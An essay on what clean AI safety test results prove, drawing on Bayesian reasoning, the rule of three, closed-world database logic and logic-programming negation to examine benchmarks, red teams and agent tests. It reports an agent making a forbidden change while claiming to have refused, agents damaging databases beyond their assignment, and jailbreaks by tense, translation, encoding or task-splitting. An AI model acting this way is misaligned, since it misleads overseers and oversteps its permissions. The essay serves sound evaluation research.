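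An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and take a clean result as a sign that the model is hiding something. In 1942 Earl Warren, later chief justice of the United States, argued in a similar way that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a sign that they were planning some. The website Read the Sequences works through his argument with Bayes' rule. Secret saboteurs might well wait, but people who are not saboteurs are even less likely to commit sabotage, so its absence is evidence against a plot. Likewise, a clean result suggests that a model is hiding something only if a model with nothing to hide would be less likely to get that result than one that is hiding something, for example because honest models usually make a few careless mistakes on the test.

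### Agreement on the direction but not the amount

The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, and suggests that the slogan denying this can be read charitably as meaning that the evidence is usually very weak. Strevens (2008) offers another reading in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper. He discusses an expedition that looks for a fossil of an intermediate form between two species and doesn't find one. Everyone can agree that this counts against the form's existence. How much it counts depends on the probability that the expedition would have missed the fossil, which depends on where the animals lived, how often their bodies fossilised and where the expedition dug. Experts may disagree about all of these, so Strevens proposes that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence.

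Finding a fossil, by contrast, settles the matter however likely the expedition was to miss it, because nobody could find a fossil of a form that never existed. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same asymmetry, so a failed attempt is only as informative as the testers' estimate of how often they would miss the ability. Strevens argues that agreeing that a failed search counts against the intermediate form's existence is worthless without some agreement on how much it counts, because nobody could then tell whether the form never existed or the search was too short. For an evaluation report, "worthless" goes a little too far, since a reader with a rough idea of the miss rate can still draw a rough conclusion. But the argument is a good reason to want measured detection rates.

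### The closed-world assumption as a matter of degree

Arguments from ignorance look less mysterious in this light. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook fallacies are weak arguments of an acceptable kind. In their later paper, Hahn and colleagues give a formula for the strength of "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed". Let *h* be the probability, before the test, that the drug is toxic. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity and *c* its selectivity, the probability that it shows no effect if the drug is safe. Then:

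> P(not toxic, given no effect) = c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + (1 − s)h]

If a drug is equally likely to be safe or toxic before a test with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a selectivity of 0.95, a clean result makes it 70% likely that the drug is safe, and a positive result makes it 92% likely that the drug is toxic. Hahn and colleagues show that, from even odds, positive results are more convincing than clean ones if selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Many tests of dangerous capabilities probably meet this condition. Testers can usually check whether an attack worked, so they rarely raise false alarms, but they may often miss a capability.

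Hahn and colleagues also discuss Clark's negation as failure and Reiter's closed-world assumption, and credit the philosopher Douglas Walton with pointing out in 1992 their parallel with arguments from ignorance. They treat closure as a matter of degree, whereas for Reiter a database is either closed or not. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic is asked about a colleague and replies, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but it means he is coming if everyone has. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

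Bayes' rule quantifies the in-between cases. Suppose Smith was equally likely to come or stay away, and 90% of the people who are staying away have already written to say so. If Smith hasn't written, there is a 91% chance that he is coming. The 90% is a sensitivity, the probability that the record would contain a message from Smith if he were staying away. An evaluator who assumes that the tests would certainly have revealed a capability sets this number to 100%, as a program does when it applies the closed-world assumption.

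Readers can apply the same reasoning to what a developer leaves out. *'Damned by faint praise'* builds closure into Bayes' theorem to explain why weakly positive information can lower someone's opinion. If a job reference praises only the candidate's punctuality, the reader assumes that the referee would have mentioned anything better. Similarly, if a system card has one vague sentence about weapons testing, readers may be justified in assuming that the developer had nothing more reassuring to report, unless it had other reasons to withhold details.

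### The rule of three

For repeated trials, such as the 520 prompts, a short calculation gives the highest harm rate that a clean result leaves plausible. Let *p* be the probability that a prompt of the kind tested produces a harmful output. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

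> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

AdvBench has 520 prompts, so 3/n is 0.58%. The exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one harmful output per 174 prompts. A model with a clean result on AdvBench could therefore still produce thousands of harmful outputs in a million similar requests.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known among doctors with their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The drug safety guide *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with no complications in 30 operations could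 still have a true complication rate of nearly 10%.

The rule also depends on noticing every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If an automatic scorer recognises only half of a model's harmful outputs, the bound from 520 prompts doubles to about 1.15%.

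A "95% upper bound" of 0.57% means that a model with a harm rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 520 prompts cleanly. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 0.57%. By Bayes' rule, that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the value that the rate is 95% likely to fall below happens to be 0.57% as well. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to express ignorance, it is 0.37%.

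*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to this apparent neutrality and recommends using whatever is already known. It also warns that basing decisions on upper bounds because they seem cautious can lead to bad choices. Suppose a developer has tested an old safeguard on 2,000 prompts and a new one on 100, with no failures in either test. The bounds are 0.15% and 3%, and they differ only because the new safeguard was tested on fewer prompts. A manager who treats them as the actual failure rates will keep the old safeguard, even if engineers have strong reasons to think the new one is better.

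### From common harms to rare ones

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, shows how much a clean result should change someone's confidence in one specific possibility over another, which an upper bound does not show. Kaur compares a dangerous harm rate with half that rate, because developers often report that they have halved a problem.

Suppose the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000. A model with this rate gets through 520 prompts cleanly 59% of the time, and a model with half the rate does so 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 divided by 0.77, which is also about 0.77, so a clean result lowers a 50% probability of the dangerous rate only to 44%. If the alternative is a model that never produces harmful output, the ratio is 0.59 and the probability falls to 37%. The same calculation for other rates gives these results, starting from 50% each time:

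| Dangerous rate | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Probability of danger after a pass, compared with half the rate | Compared with a rate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 50% | 50% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against harms as common as 1 in 100. Kaur uses this against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. The same result is almost useless for harms of 1 in 10,000 or rarer, and many of the outcomes people fear most could be that rare.

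More prompts help, but a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. Kaur finds that with a limit of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur also derives a stricter target by weighing the two possible mistakes. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a developer who starts at even odds should release only when the odds of danger have fallen to 1 in 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. These figures compare the dangerous rate with half that rate. Comparing it with zero would cut them roughly in half, but the larger figure would still far exceed the size of any benchmark Kaur reviewed.

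Kaur also calculates a "crossing rate", at which a clean result and a single harmful output carry equal evidence. For 520 prompts it is about 1 in 750. Below that rate, the harmful output carries more evidence. At 1 in 10,000, it raises a 50% probability of danger to 66%, while a clean result lowers it only to 49%. Above the crossing rate, the clean result carries more evidence, and at 1 in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much.

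A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a single harmful output is also evidence that the rate is lower than 1 in 100. This last figure therefore doesn't show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a failure. Kaur acknowledges that a failure becomes reassuring when the rate being tested is above about 1 in 375. Above that point, both results are reassuring, though the clean one is more so. Between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, the two results point in opposite directions, and the clean one is stronger evidence.

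### "Capable" and "incapable"

Kaur understates how much evidence a clean result can give that a model is incapable of producing a harmful output. Kaur writes that the likelihood ratio is about 1 "whatever n is", because harmful outputs are rare even in a capable model, but this holds only while the number of trials multiplied by the harm rate is well below 1. If a capable model produces a harmful output in one of every 1,000 trials, the ratio is 0.59 after 520 clean trials, 0.12 after 2,100 and 0.007 after 5,000. All three numbers appear in Kaur's own table of the chances that a dangerous model passes.

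The remark has a better defence than the one Kaur gives. A model may be capable of something it would never do in this test, perhaps because it needs a tool the testers did not provide. Its rate in the test is then zero, the same as an incapable model's, so the ratio stays at exactly 1 however many prompts the testers send.

The ratio can also be much smaller. Suppose someone thinks a capable model is equally likely to have any harm rate from 0 to 100%. The average chance of 520 clean results is then 1 in 521, and a 50% probability that the model is capable falls to 0.2%. Few people would accept this assumption for a carefully trained model, since it implies that half of all capable models comply with most harmful prompts, but the 520 results don't rule it out as a starting point. A reader who starts at 50% can therefore end at 50%, 37% or 0.2% on the same data, depending on what "capable"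 means. This is the disagreement Strevens described in the case of the fossil. A developer can avoid much of it by stating which harm rate it means to rule out.

### Red-team campaigns

The formula used for a fixed list of prompts also works for a red team if each complete campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11, and a 50% probability of danger falls to 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

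If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of the acceptably safe models, a failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 40%. Five failed campaigns of this kind are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign, although both kinds succeed against 90% of dangerous models.

Kaur's percentages are illustrative and don't come from any real red team. To measure the 90%, testers need a positive control, which is a model that has the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them. The other percentage requires negative controls and is even harder to measure.

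Counting the trials also takes care. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If a developer counts the messages as 100 independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. With one trial, the rule gives no useful bound, since a model that fails in 95% of such trials would still have a 5% chance of passing one. A second independent trial would mean starting over, preferably with another expert.

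### Prompts that resemble each other

Benchmark prompts are seldom independent either. Authors often write a few templates and produce many variations, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

> effective number of prompts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and *ρ*, the correlation within groups, runs from 0 for unrelated responses to 1 for identical ones. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. In groups of 25 with the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the bound is nearly 2%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for formal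 reports.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 does not report enough to make the correction. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but reported only that four prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can work out the rate per response from the published figures.

Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers, the newest from May 2025. They reported exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials for only one result, and they reported the correlations for none. Kaur describes the review as preliminary, and it predates the 2026 system cards.

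The paper also compares eight benchmarks. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to give a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 less than a 5% chance of passing. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 prompts, but the largest benchmark has 2,100. Telling two models apart takes more prompts. If one model's harm rate is 1 in 100 and another's is half that, AdvBench would detect the difference only 23% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

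This comparison is calculated from the sizes of the benchmarks and from harm rates that Kaur assumed. It does not measure the benchmarks' quality, and two of the eight do not measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The comparison also assumes that the prompts resemble what users and attackers will send.

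### Damage that occurs only on some runs

AI agents, which act on computer systems as well as writing text, can cause damage in one run and complete the same task safely in the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often a single test would miss such damage, using 2,128 runs of nine models on simulated customer-service and IT tasks. After each run, software compared the database with its original state and recorded any irreversible change outside the agent's assignment as damage. In the main task, the agent was supposed to wait for a board's approval before changing a system.

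No model damaged the database every time it attempted a task. With the four models used to develop the test, Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage at least once. A single run of one of these combinations was clean 80% of the time on average. Three other models, not previously exposed to the test, produced only five such combinations, for which the average was 57.5%. Khurdi had decided in advance that fewer than eight combinations would be too few to confirm the 80% figure, and so reports the 57.5% figure as underpowered. Weighting the five combinations by how often each produced damage would lower that figure to 49.4%.

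The 80% figure does not show how common such behaviour is in real work, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that agents would damage the database on some runs but not others. It also covers only combinations that produced damage within eight runs. A combination that did so once in eight has a miss rate of 87.5%, so the average could not have been higher than that. An agent that damages a database once in 1,000 runs would almost certainly have caused no damage in eight, and would have been left out of the average. For rare damage, the true miss rate of a single run is much closer to 100%.

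The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, in five of 32 runs. Khurdi had classed the tests of frontier models as exploratory from the start. A single run at this rate misses the damage 84% of the time. To find out how many clean runs would bring the chance of missing it below 5%, multiply 27/32 by itself until the product is small enough:

> (27/32)¹⁷ = 5.6%
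>
> (27/32)¹⁸ = 4.7%

The answer is 18 runs if the true rate is five in 32. But that rate is an estimate, with a 95% interval from 5.3% to 32.8%. Eight runs would be enough at the top of this range, while it would take about 55 at the bottom.

Khurdi concludes that testing tasks before deployment cannot certify an agent, and recommends checks just before the agent makes an irreversible change. The recommendation is sensible, but the results don't justify so broad a conclusion about testing. They show that one run is far too few, but 18 runs of a simulated task may take few resources. Testing becomes impractical only when damage is much rarer, or when there are too many tasks to repeat each one.

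Repeating a test also does not reveal damage that the testers' methods cannot detect. In 12 of 16 runs of the main task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. Anyone grading only the transcript would have recorded 12 safe refusals. On the same task, the three models new to the test caused damage 20 times, and the simulation's original checks recorded 18 of those cases as successes because they did not cover the fields that the agent had altered.

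### Choosing the number of trials in advance

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse these calculations by starting from the success rate that would be unacceptable and working out how many trials are needed to rule it out. When they applied this to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. In the running example, 520 clean prompts are enough to reject a harm rate of 1 in 100 at the usual 5% level, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000.

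Evaluators can sometimes run fewer trials by calculating the likelihood ratio as they go and stopping once it is decisive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But evaluators have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because testing until the results look good raises the chance of error above the stated 5%.

Testing for several capabilities requires more trials, because each test is another chance to miss a dangerous one. If a model had 20 dangerous capabilities and each test had a 5% chance of missing its capability, the chance of missing at least one would be 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi discuss, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and 520 clean prompts for each, the permitted error per test drops from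 5% to 0.5%, and the upper bound on each harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 1%.

### The limits of failure-free testing

Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, for which a common target was no more than one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). They concluded that testing alone could not establish such reliability, even if every test was flawless.

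Their argument includes a useful rule of thumb. Someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about a system's reliability, and then sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for the same time again. For the 520 prompts, if every harm rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next *m* prompts are also clean is

> 521 / (521 + m)

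This gives a 50% chance of no failures in another 520 prompts and a 0.05% chance of none in another million. A clean benchmark result therefore provides very little support for a developer's promise that a model with millions of users will never produce a certain output.

People can still justifiably expect very high reliability, but most of their confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as a simple design that engineers can analyse completely or a long record with similar systems. Kaur likewise concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence when the harm is too rare for benchmarks. Such evidence is harder to get for AI than for a simple control program, because nobody can yet work out everything a large model might do from its weights.

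Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of prompts by estimating how likely each one was to produce a harmful answer. A model generates text by sampling, so a prompt that produced a refusal might have produced a harmful answer with some small probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each prompt. They found that the highest values rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so they could forecast risks at up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. In the running example, where the count of harmful answers is zero, a developer might learn from these estimates that the worst of the 520 prompts had a one-in-five chance of producing one, or that none had a chance above one in a billion.

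Such a forecast is still an extrapolation. It can fail if the pattern changes at larger scales, or if attackers find a kind of prompt the sample did not contain.

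## What a clean result says about cases nobody tested

The bounds calculated from 520 clean prompts apply only to prompts drawn from the same source, but users and attackers may send something quite different. A database can avoid this problem by listing everything it is about. Reiter's school has four teachers and three students, so there are exactly twelve pairs to ask about. The assumption that nothing else exists is called domain closure. Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues (2007), in *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases*, consider it drastic even for databases, which often don't list everything.

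An AI evaluator cannot list every message that would produce a harmful answer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible messages of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but nobody knows in advance which of the others would produce a harmful answer. The evaluator would also have to consider other languages, more skilful users and models with different tools. Lists of forbidden actions have the same problem. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that a dangerous program has infinitely many variants that do the same thing, so no blacklist can contain them all.

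### From the test to actual use

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with every one in Welsh. If all 520 test prompts are in English, it gets a perfect score. Let *w* be the share of harmful requests in actual use that are in Welsh. Then:

> harm rate in use = (1 − w) × rate in English + w × rate in Welsh

The harm rate is 0 in English and 1 in Welsh, so the harm rate in use equals *w*, the share of use that is in Welsh. The test result is the same whether *w* is 0 or 1, so it puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use. Kaur makes this argument in general form, with harm confined to cases that are very rare in the test but very common in use.

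If 30% of harmful requests are of kinds the test did not cover, the harm rate in use could be as high as 30.4%, even with a bound of 0.57% for the kinds it did cover. Testing a million English prompts would only lower that limit to about 30%.

To get a useful bound, an evaluator needs an assumption that links the test to actual use. One such assumption is that no request is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test. Let P(x) be the share of request *x* in use, Q(x) its share in the test, and h(x) the probability that it produces a harmful output. Since P(x) is at most k × Q(x),

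> rate in use = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ k × Σ Q(x)h(x) = k × rate in the test

With *k* = 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If people send some request that the test could never include, no value of *k* is large enough.

For ordinary users, a developer can keep *k* close to 1 by testing on a random sample of real requests. Existing benchmarks are not such samples. Kaur found that their prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries. Attackers are harder to sample, because an attacker who finds a kind of request that works can send only that kind, even if it makes up just a millionth of the test.

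Another possible link between tested and untested cases is that the model refuses because it recognises the harm rather than the wording. Evaluators can partly check this by testing the model with kinds of attack they held back earlier. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it, so evaluators should not assume this link holds.

Evaluators can estimate how many kinds of request a sample has missed. Razniewski and colleagues describe ways to estimate what a database lacks, some borrowed from biologists who count animals. If a biologist marks seven fish in a pond and 40% of the next day's catch have marks, the pond contains about 17 fish. Another method uses the items that appear only once. If every kind of request in a sample appeared once, many more probably exist, but if each appeared several times, few are likely to be missing.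 These methods require random samples and kinds with clear boundaries. Razniewski and colleagues note that nobody can say how many hobbies Einstein had, since eating chocolate might count as one. Kinds of attack are similarly vague, and attackers deliberately look for new ones.

### Databases that are complete only in part

Database researchers handle incomplete data with local closure, in which a database records which of its parts are complete and the closed-world assumption applies only to those parts. *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (Motro, 1986) describes a music database that contains every recording by domestic record companies but not every foreign one. If a user asks for CBS's recordings of Beethoven symphonies, the answer is complete because CBS is a domestic company. If the user asks for all recordings that feature Toscanini, the system can warn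 that the answer is complete only for domestic ones. Motro also points out that when a search of a complete part finds nothing, the system can tell the user authoritatively that no such recording exists.

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built this idea into a program that carried out tasks on Unix computers. After it ran `ls -a`, a command that lists every file in a directory, it recorded the files and also the fact that there were no others. To decide whether a statement was true, it used three steps:

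1. If the statement is in the records, give the recorded answer.
2. If it is not, but the records are complete for statements of that kind, answer "false".
3. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

The program did not simply assume that its records were complete. It had run a command that was known to list everything.

In an example from the same paper, the program is looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It queries the airline and finds none. If the airline's information about its own flights is known to be complete, the program can stop searching without contacting any travel agents.

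Now suppose a database contains every Alaska flight on this route, but only some of the flights by other airlines. In this invented timetable, the only entries are an Alaska flight at nine and a United flight at three:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does Alaska have a flight at noon? | No | All its flights are in the database |
| Does United have a flight at noon? | Unknown | Some of its flights may be missing |
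| Does any airline have a flight at noon? | Unknown | An airline other than Alaska might |
| Does any airline have a flight at three? | Yes | The database contains one |

Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues call the complete part of a database its "window of expertise". In their notation, the statement about Alaska is

> LCWA(Flight(airline, hour), airline = Alaska)

where LCWA stands for "local closed-world assumption". It means that if Alaska has a flight at some hour, the database contains that flight. A window that covers everything gives Reiter's closed-world assumption, and an empty one gives the open-world assumption.

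For more complicated questions, it can be hard to tell whether the complete parts of a database are enough. Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, showed that they are enough exactly when adding the missing entries could not change the answer. A later patent, Levy (1999), *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, gives the example of a film database that is complete only from 1960 onwards. A list of directors whose films have won Oscars since 1965 is complete, because no missing film could add a name. A list of the directors of films now showing in New York may not be, because a cinema might be showing a film from the 1950s.

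An evaluator can apply Levy's question to a claim of absence by asking whether any untested case could make the claim false. Almost any untested prompt could make "the chatbot will not produce instructions for making a nerve agent" false.

### A scoped sentence for an evaluation report

That was the conclusion of the invented company whose dozen attackers spent two weeks on its chatbot. A more careful report might state:

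> Between 2 and 13 November 2026, twelve people with chemistry degrees but no experience attacking chatbots each spent 60 hours trying to get version 2.1 to give them instructions for making a nerve agent. They wrote in English on the public website, with web search switched on, and could not retrain the model. None got usable instructions.

The report leaves unknown whether a safety problem would appear in version 2.2, in a retrained copy, with prompts in Russian or with experienced attackers. The date of the tests matters because new methods of attack may have appeared since.

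The sentence is still weaker than the statement about Alaska. It is a complete record of whether these twelve people succeeded, but not of what the chatbot would do for others like them. If the twelve worked separately and were a random sample of such people, zero successes gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the share who would succeed. The company should print that bound alongside "none of them got usable instructions", because the bound is much less reassuring.

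Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each category of harm. The entries include the exact number of trials, the method's success rate on a model known to have the problem, and how much the tests differ from each kind of actual use. The template has no separate entries for the date or the attackers' skill, which would be worth adding.

A sentence that covers only twelve chemists does not help a manager decide whether to release a model to everyone who will use it, but leaving out the scope doesn't add any evidence about the other users. The developer can either test more of the conditions in which people will use the model or release it only under conditions close to those it tested.

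### Three clean tests and a leak

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's customer records and could leak them by email, by file upload or through a web request. Testers try each route separately and find no leak. They then test the whole system, and a planted record turns up on an outside server. The logs don't show how it got there, but the testers know that one of these is true:

> email leaks, or upload leaks, or web request leaks

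This has the same form as Reiter's "Pa or Pb". If the testers treat each clean result as proof that the route is safe, they have to conclude that none of the three routes leaks, which contradicts the planted record. As with the two fuses, they should keep the claim that at least one route leaks and mark each individual route as unknown.

The clean results are still useful evidence. Suppose exactly one of the three routes leaks, each was equally likely to be the leaking one before testing, and the tests would have caught a leak 80% of the time for email, 80% for uploads and 50% for web requests. The chances of missing it were 20%, 20% and 50%. Dividing each by their total, 90%, gives a 22% probability that the leak is in email, 22% for uploads and 56% for web requests. The testers should therefore look at web requests first.

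They should also question whether the list of routes is complete. The agent may have used a fourth route that nobody thought of, such as a calendar invitation or a combination of tools that are safe when used separately.

### Parts that are safe separately

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, found failures of this second kind in experiments on agents that update their own harness, the software that gives a model its memory, instructions and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that is allowed to use the bank accounts in the agent's memory, and another adds a bank account to that memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

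The researchers tested updates that nobody had designed to cause harm. For each pair, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one separately and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three runs were safe and the last was not. This happened with 22 of 157 eligible pairs in banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and with 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 on two other benchmarks. They also tested groups of three updates in all eight combinations, and found 18 groups that failed although every single update and every pair had passed.

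The experiments used only one model, Qwen3-32B, and the failure rate varied from 1.5% to 18% between benchmarks, so they give little information about how often deployed agents fail in this way. But the 18 groups are enough to show that testing every pair does not establish that larger combinations are harmless. Similarly, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves mathematically that two agents may together be able to reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone.

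Combining models can have a similar effect. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which combinations of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for models working alone. Models can also refuse a whole task but accept its parts. In another study Franco and Gershenson cite, models refused at least 88% of complete harmful tasks, but at most 17% when the researchers divided the tasks into harmless-looking parts and sent them in separate sessions.

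Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical. If an agent's memory, instructions and tools each have 10 possible states, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three states from different components. With 100 states each, there are 1,030,000, and one more state in any component adds 10,200. Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations as the agent is about to use them. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27%, with checks on 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions. Their monitor has to recognise dangerous combinations in time, but it doesn't have to establish that every possible combination is safe.

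### Products small enough to test completely

A developer can sometimes make the set of possible outputs small enough to list. Suppose a housing office has a chatbot that can only choose among 40 replies written by its staff. No prompt can make it explain how to produce a nerve agent, because none of the replies does. The staff can confirm this by reading all 40, without hiring a red team. They still need to test whether the chatbot chooses the right reply, since telling the wrong tenant to ignore an eviction notice could do serious harm.

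Inputs can be limited too. A form with five questions and ten possible answers to each can be filled in 100,000 ways, and a developer can run the model on all of them. If the model always gives the same output for the same form, the results are a complete record for that version, and the closed-world assumption is as safe as it is for a good timetable. If the output varies, one run of each form does not give a complete record.

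When there are too many inputs to test, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, while the proof and its tools took about 20. The proof also depended on assumptions, including that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

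Nobody has comparable proofs for general-purpose AI agents, and Franco and Gershenson show that no method can work for all of them. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do anything dangerous requires predicting whether the first program will finish, which Turing proved impossible in general. A proof may still be possible for a particular agent. A general method does exist for agents with fixed limits on memory and running time, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the agent gets larger. A proof also covers only the dangers included in its specification.

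Limiting what an agent can do is often easier than proving how its model will behave. If an agent has only read access to a customer database, engineers can check the permission system and justifiably report that the agent cannot delete records. They can do this without knowing how the model would respond to every prompt, but they need to know every tool the agent has, because another tool with permission to delete records would make the report false.

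## The difference between "not shown" and "shown not to be"

An engineer who has checked an agent's permissions can show that the agent is unable to delete records, while a tester who has repeatedly asked it to delete records, without success, has only failed to show that it can. Either might write "the agent cannot delete records". Prolog has the same ambiguity, because its only "not" means that a search for a proof failed. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, saw this as an important limitation because it kept programmers from dealing directly with incomplete information, so they added a second kind of "not".

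Default negation, the older kind, is written `not p` and holds when the program cannot prove p. Strong negation, written ¬p, holds only when the program can prove that p is false. The answer to a query p is "yes" if the program proves p, "no" if it proves ¬p, and "unknown" if it proves neither. A program that proves both p and ¬p is inconsistent.

Suppose a program of this kind contains only the fact that a train leaves for York at nine. Whether one leaves at noon is now unknown. To get the answer "no", the programmer has to add a rule:

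```
¬train(Town, Hour) :- not train(Town, Hour).
```

A logic program can include a rule that no train leaves for a town at a given hour if the program cannot prove that one does. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes Gelfond and Lifschitz's remark that a rule of this form expresses the closed-world assumption for one predicate. A programmer with a full train timetable but only half a bus timetable can apply the assumption to trains alone by writing the rule for trains and not for buses.

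The programmer still has to assume that the train timetable is complete. But the assumption is now a line in the program, which a reader can find, dispute and delete. An evaluation report could contain such a line too: "If the model could do this, our tests would have revealed it."

### Crossing a railway line

*Answer Set Programming A Primer* credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with an example in which the choice of "not" is a matter of life and death. A walker should cross a railway line if no train is approaching. One way to write this is:

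```
cross :- not train.
```

A walker who follows this rule crosses whenever she has no proof that a train is coming. If she wears a blindfold and earplugs she will never have such proof, so she will always cross. The safer version uses strong negation:

```
cross :- ¬train.
```

Now she crosses only if she can prove that no train is coming. But if she never gets that proof, she will stand at the crossing forever. Slota, Baláž and Leite, in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates*, therefore use three rules:

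```
cross  :- ¬train.
wait   :- train.
listen :- not train, not ¬train.
```

The walker listens when she can prove neither that a train is coming nor that none is. To get from silence to a decision to cross, she needs one more rule, which might be:

```
¬train :- listened, not heard_train.
```

This is a closed-world assumption about her hearing, namely that if a train were coming, she would hear it. That is reasonable beside a quiet country line but reckless beside a motorway, where traffic could drown out the train. With strong negation, she still has to judge how good her search was, but she can't cross before she has searched.

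Slota and colleagues consider what a person waiting to cross a railway should record after a train has gone by. If she replaced `train` with `¬train`, she would cross immediately and might walk in front of a second train. She should only delete `train`, which makes it unknown whether a train is coming, so she listens again. Similarly, a developer that has just blocked a jailbreak no longer knows of an attack that works, but it has not shown that there are no others.

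### Two reasons for not knowing

Denecker and colleagues discuss another example from Gelfond and Lifschitz, in which a school awards scholarships. Students with high grades are eligible, and so are students with fair grades who belong to a minority. Students whose grades are neither fair nor high are not eligible. The school interviews anyone whose eligibility it cannot determine:

```
interview(X) :- not eligible(X), not ¬eligible(X).
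```

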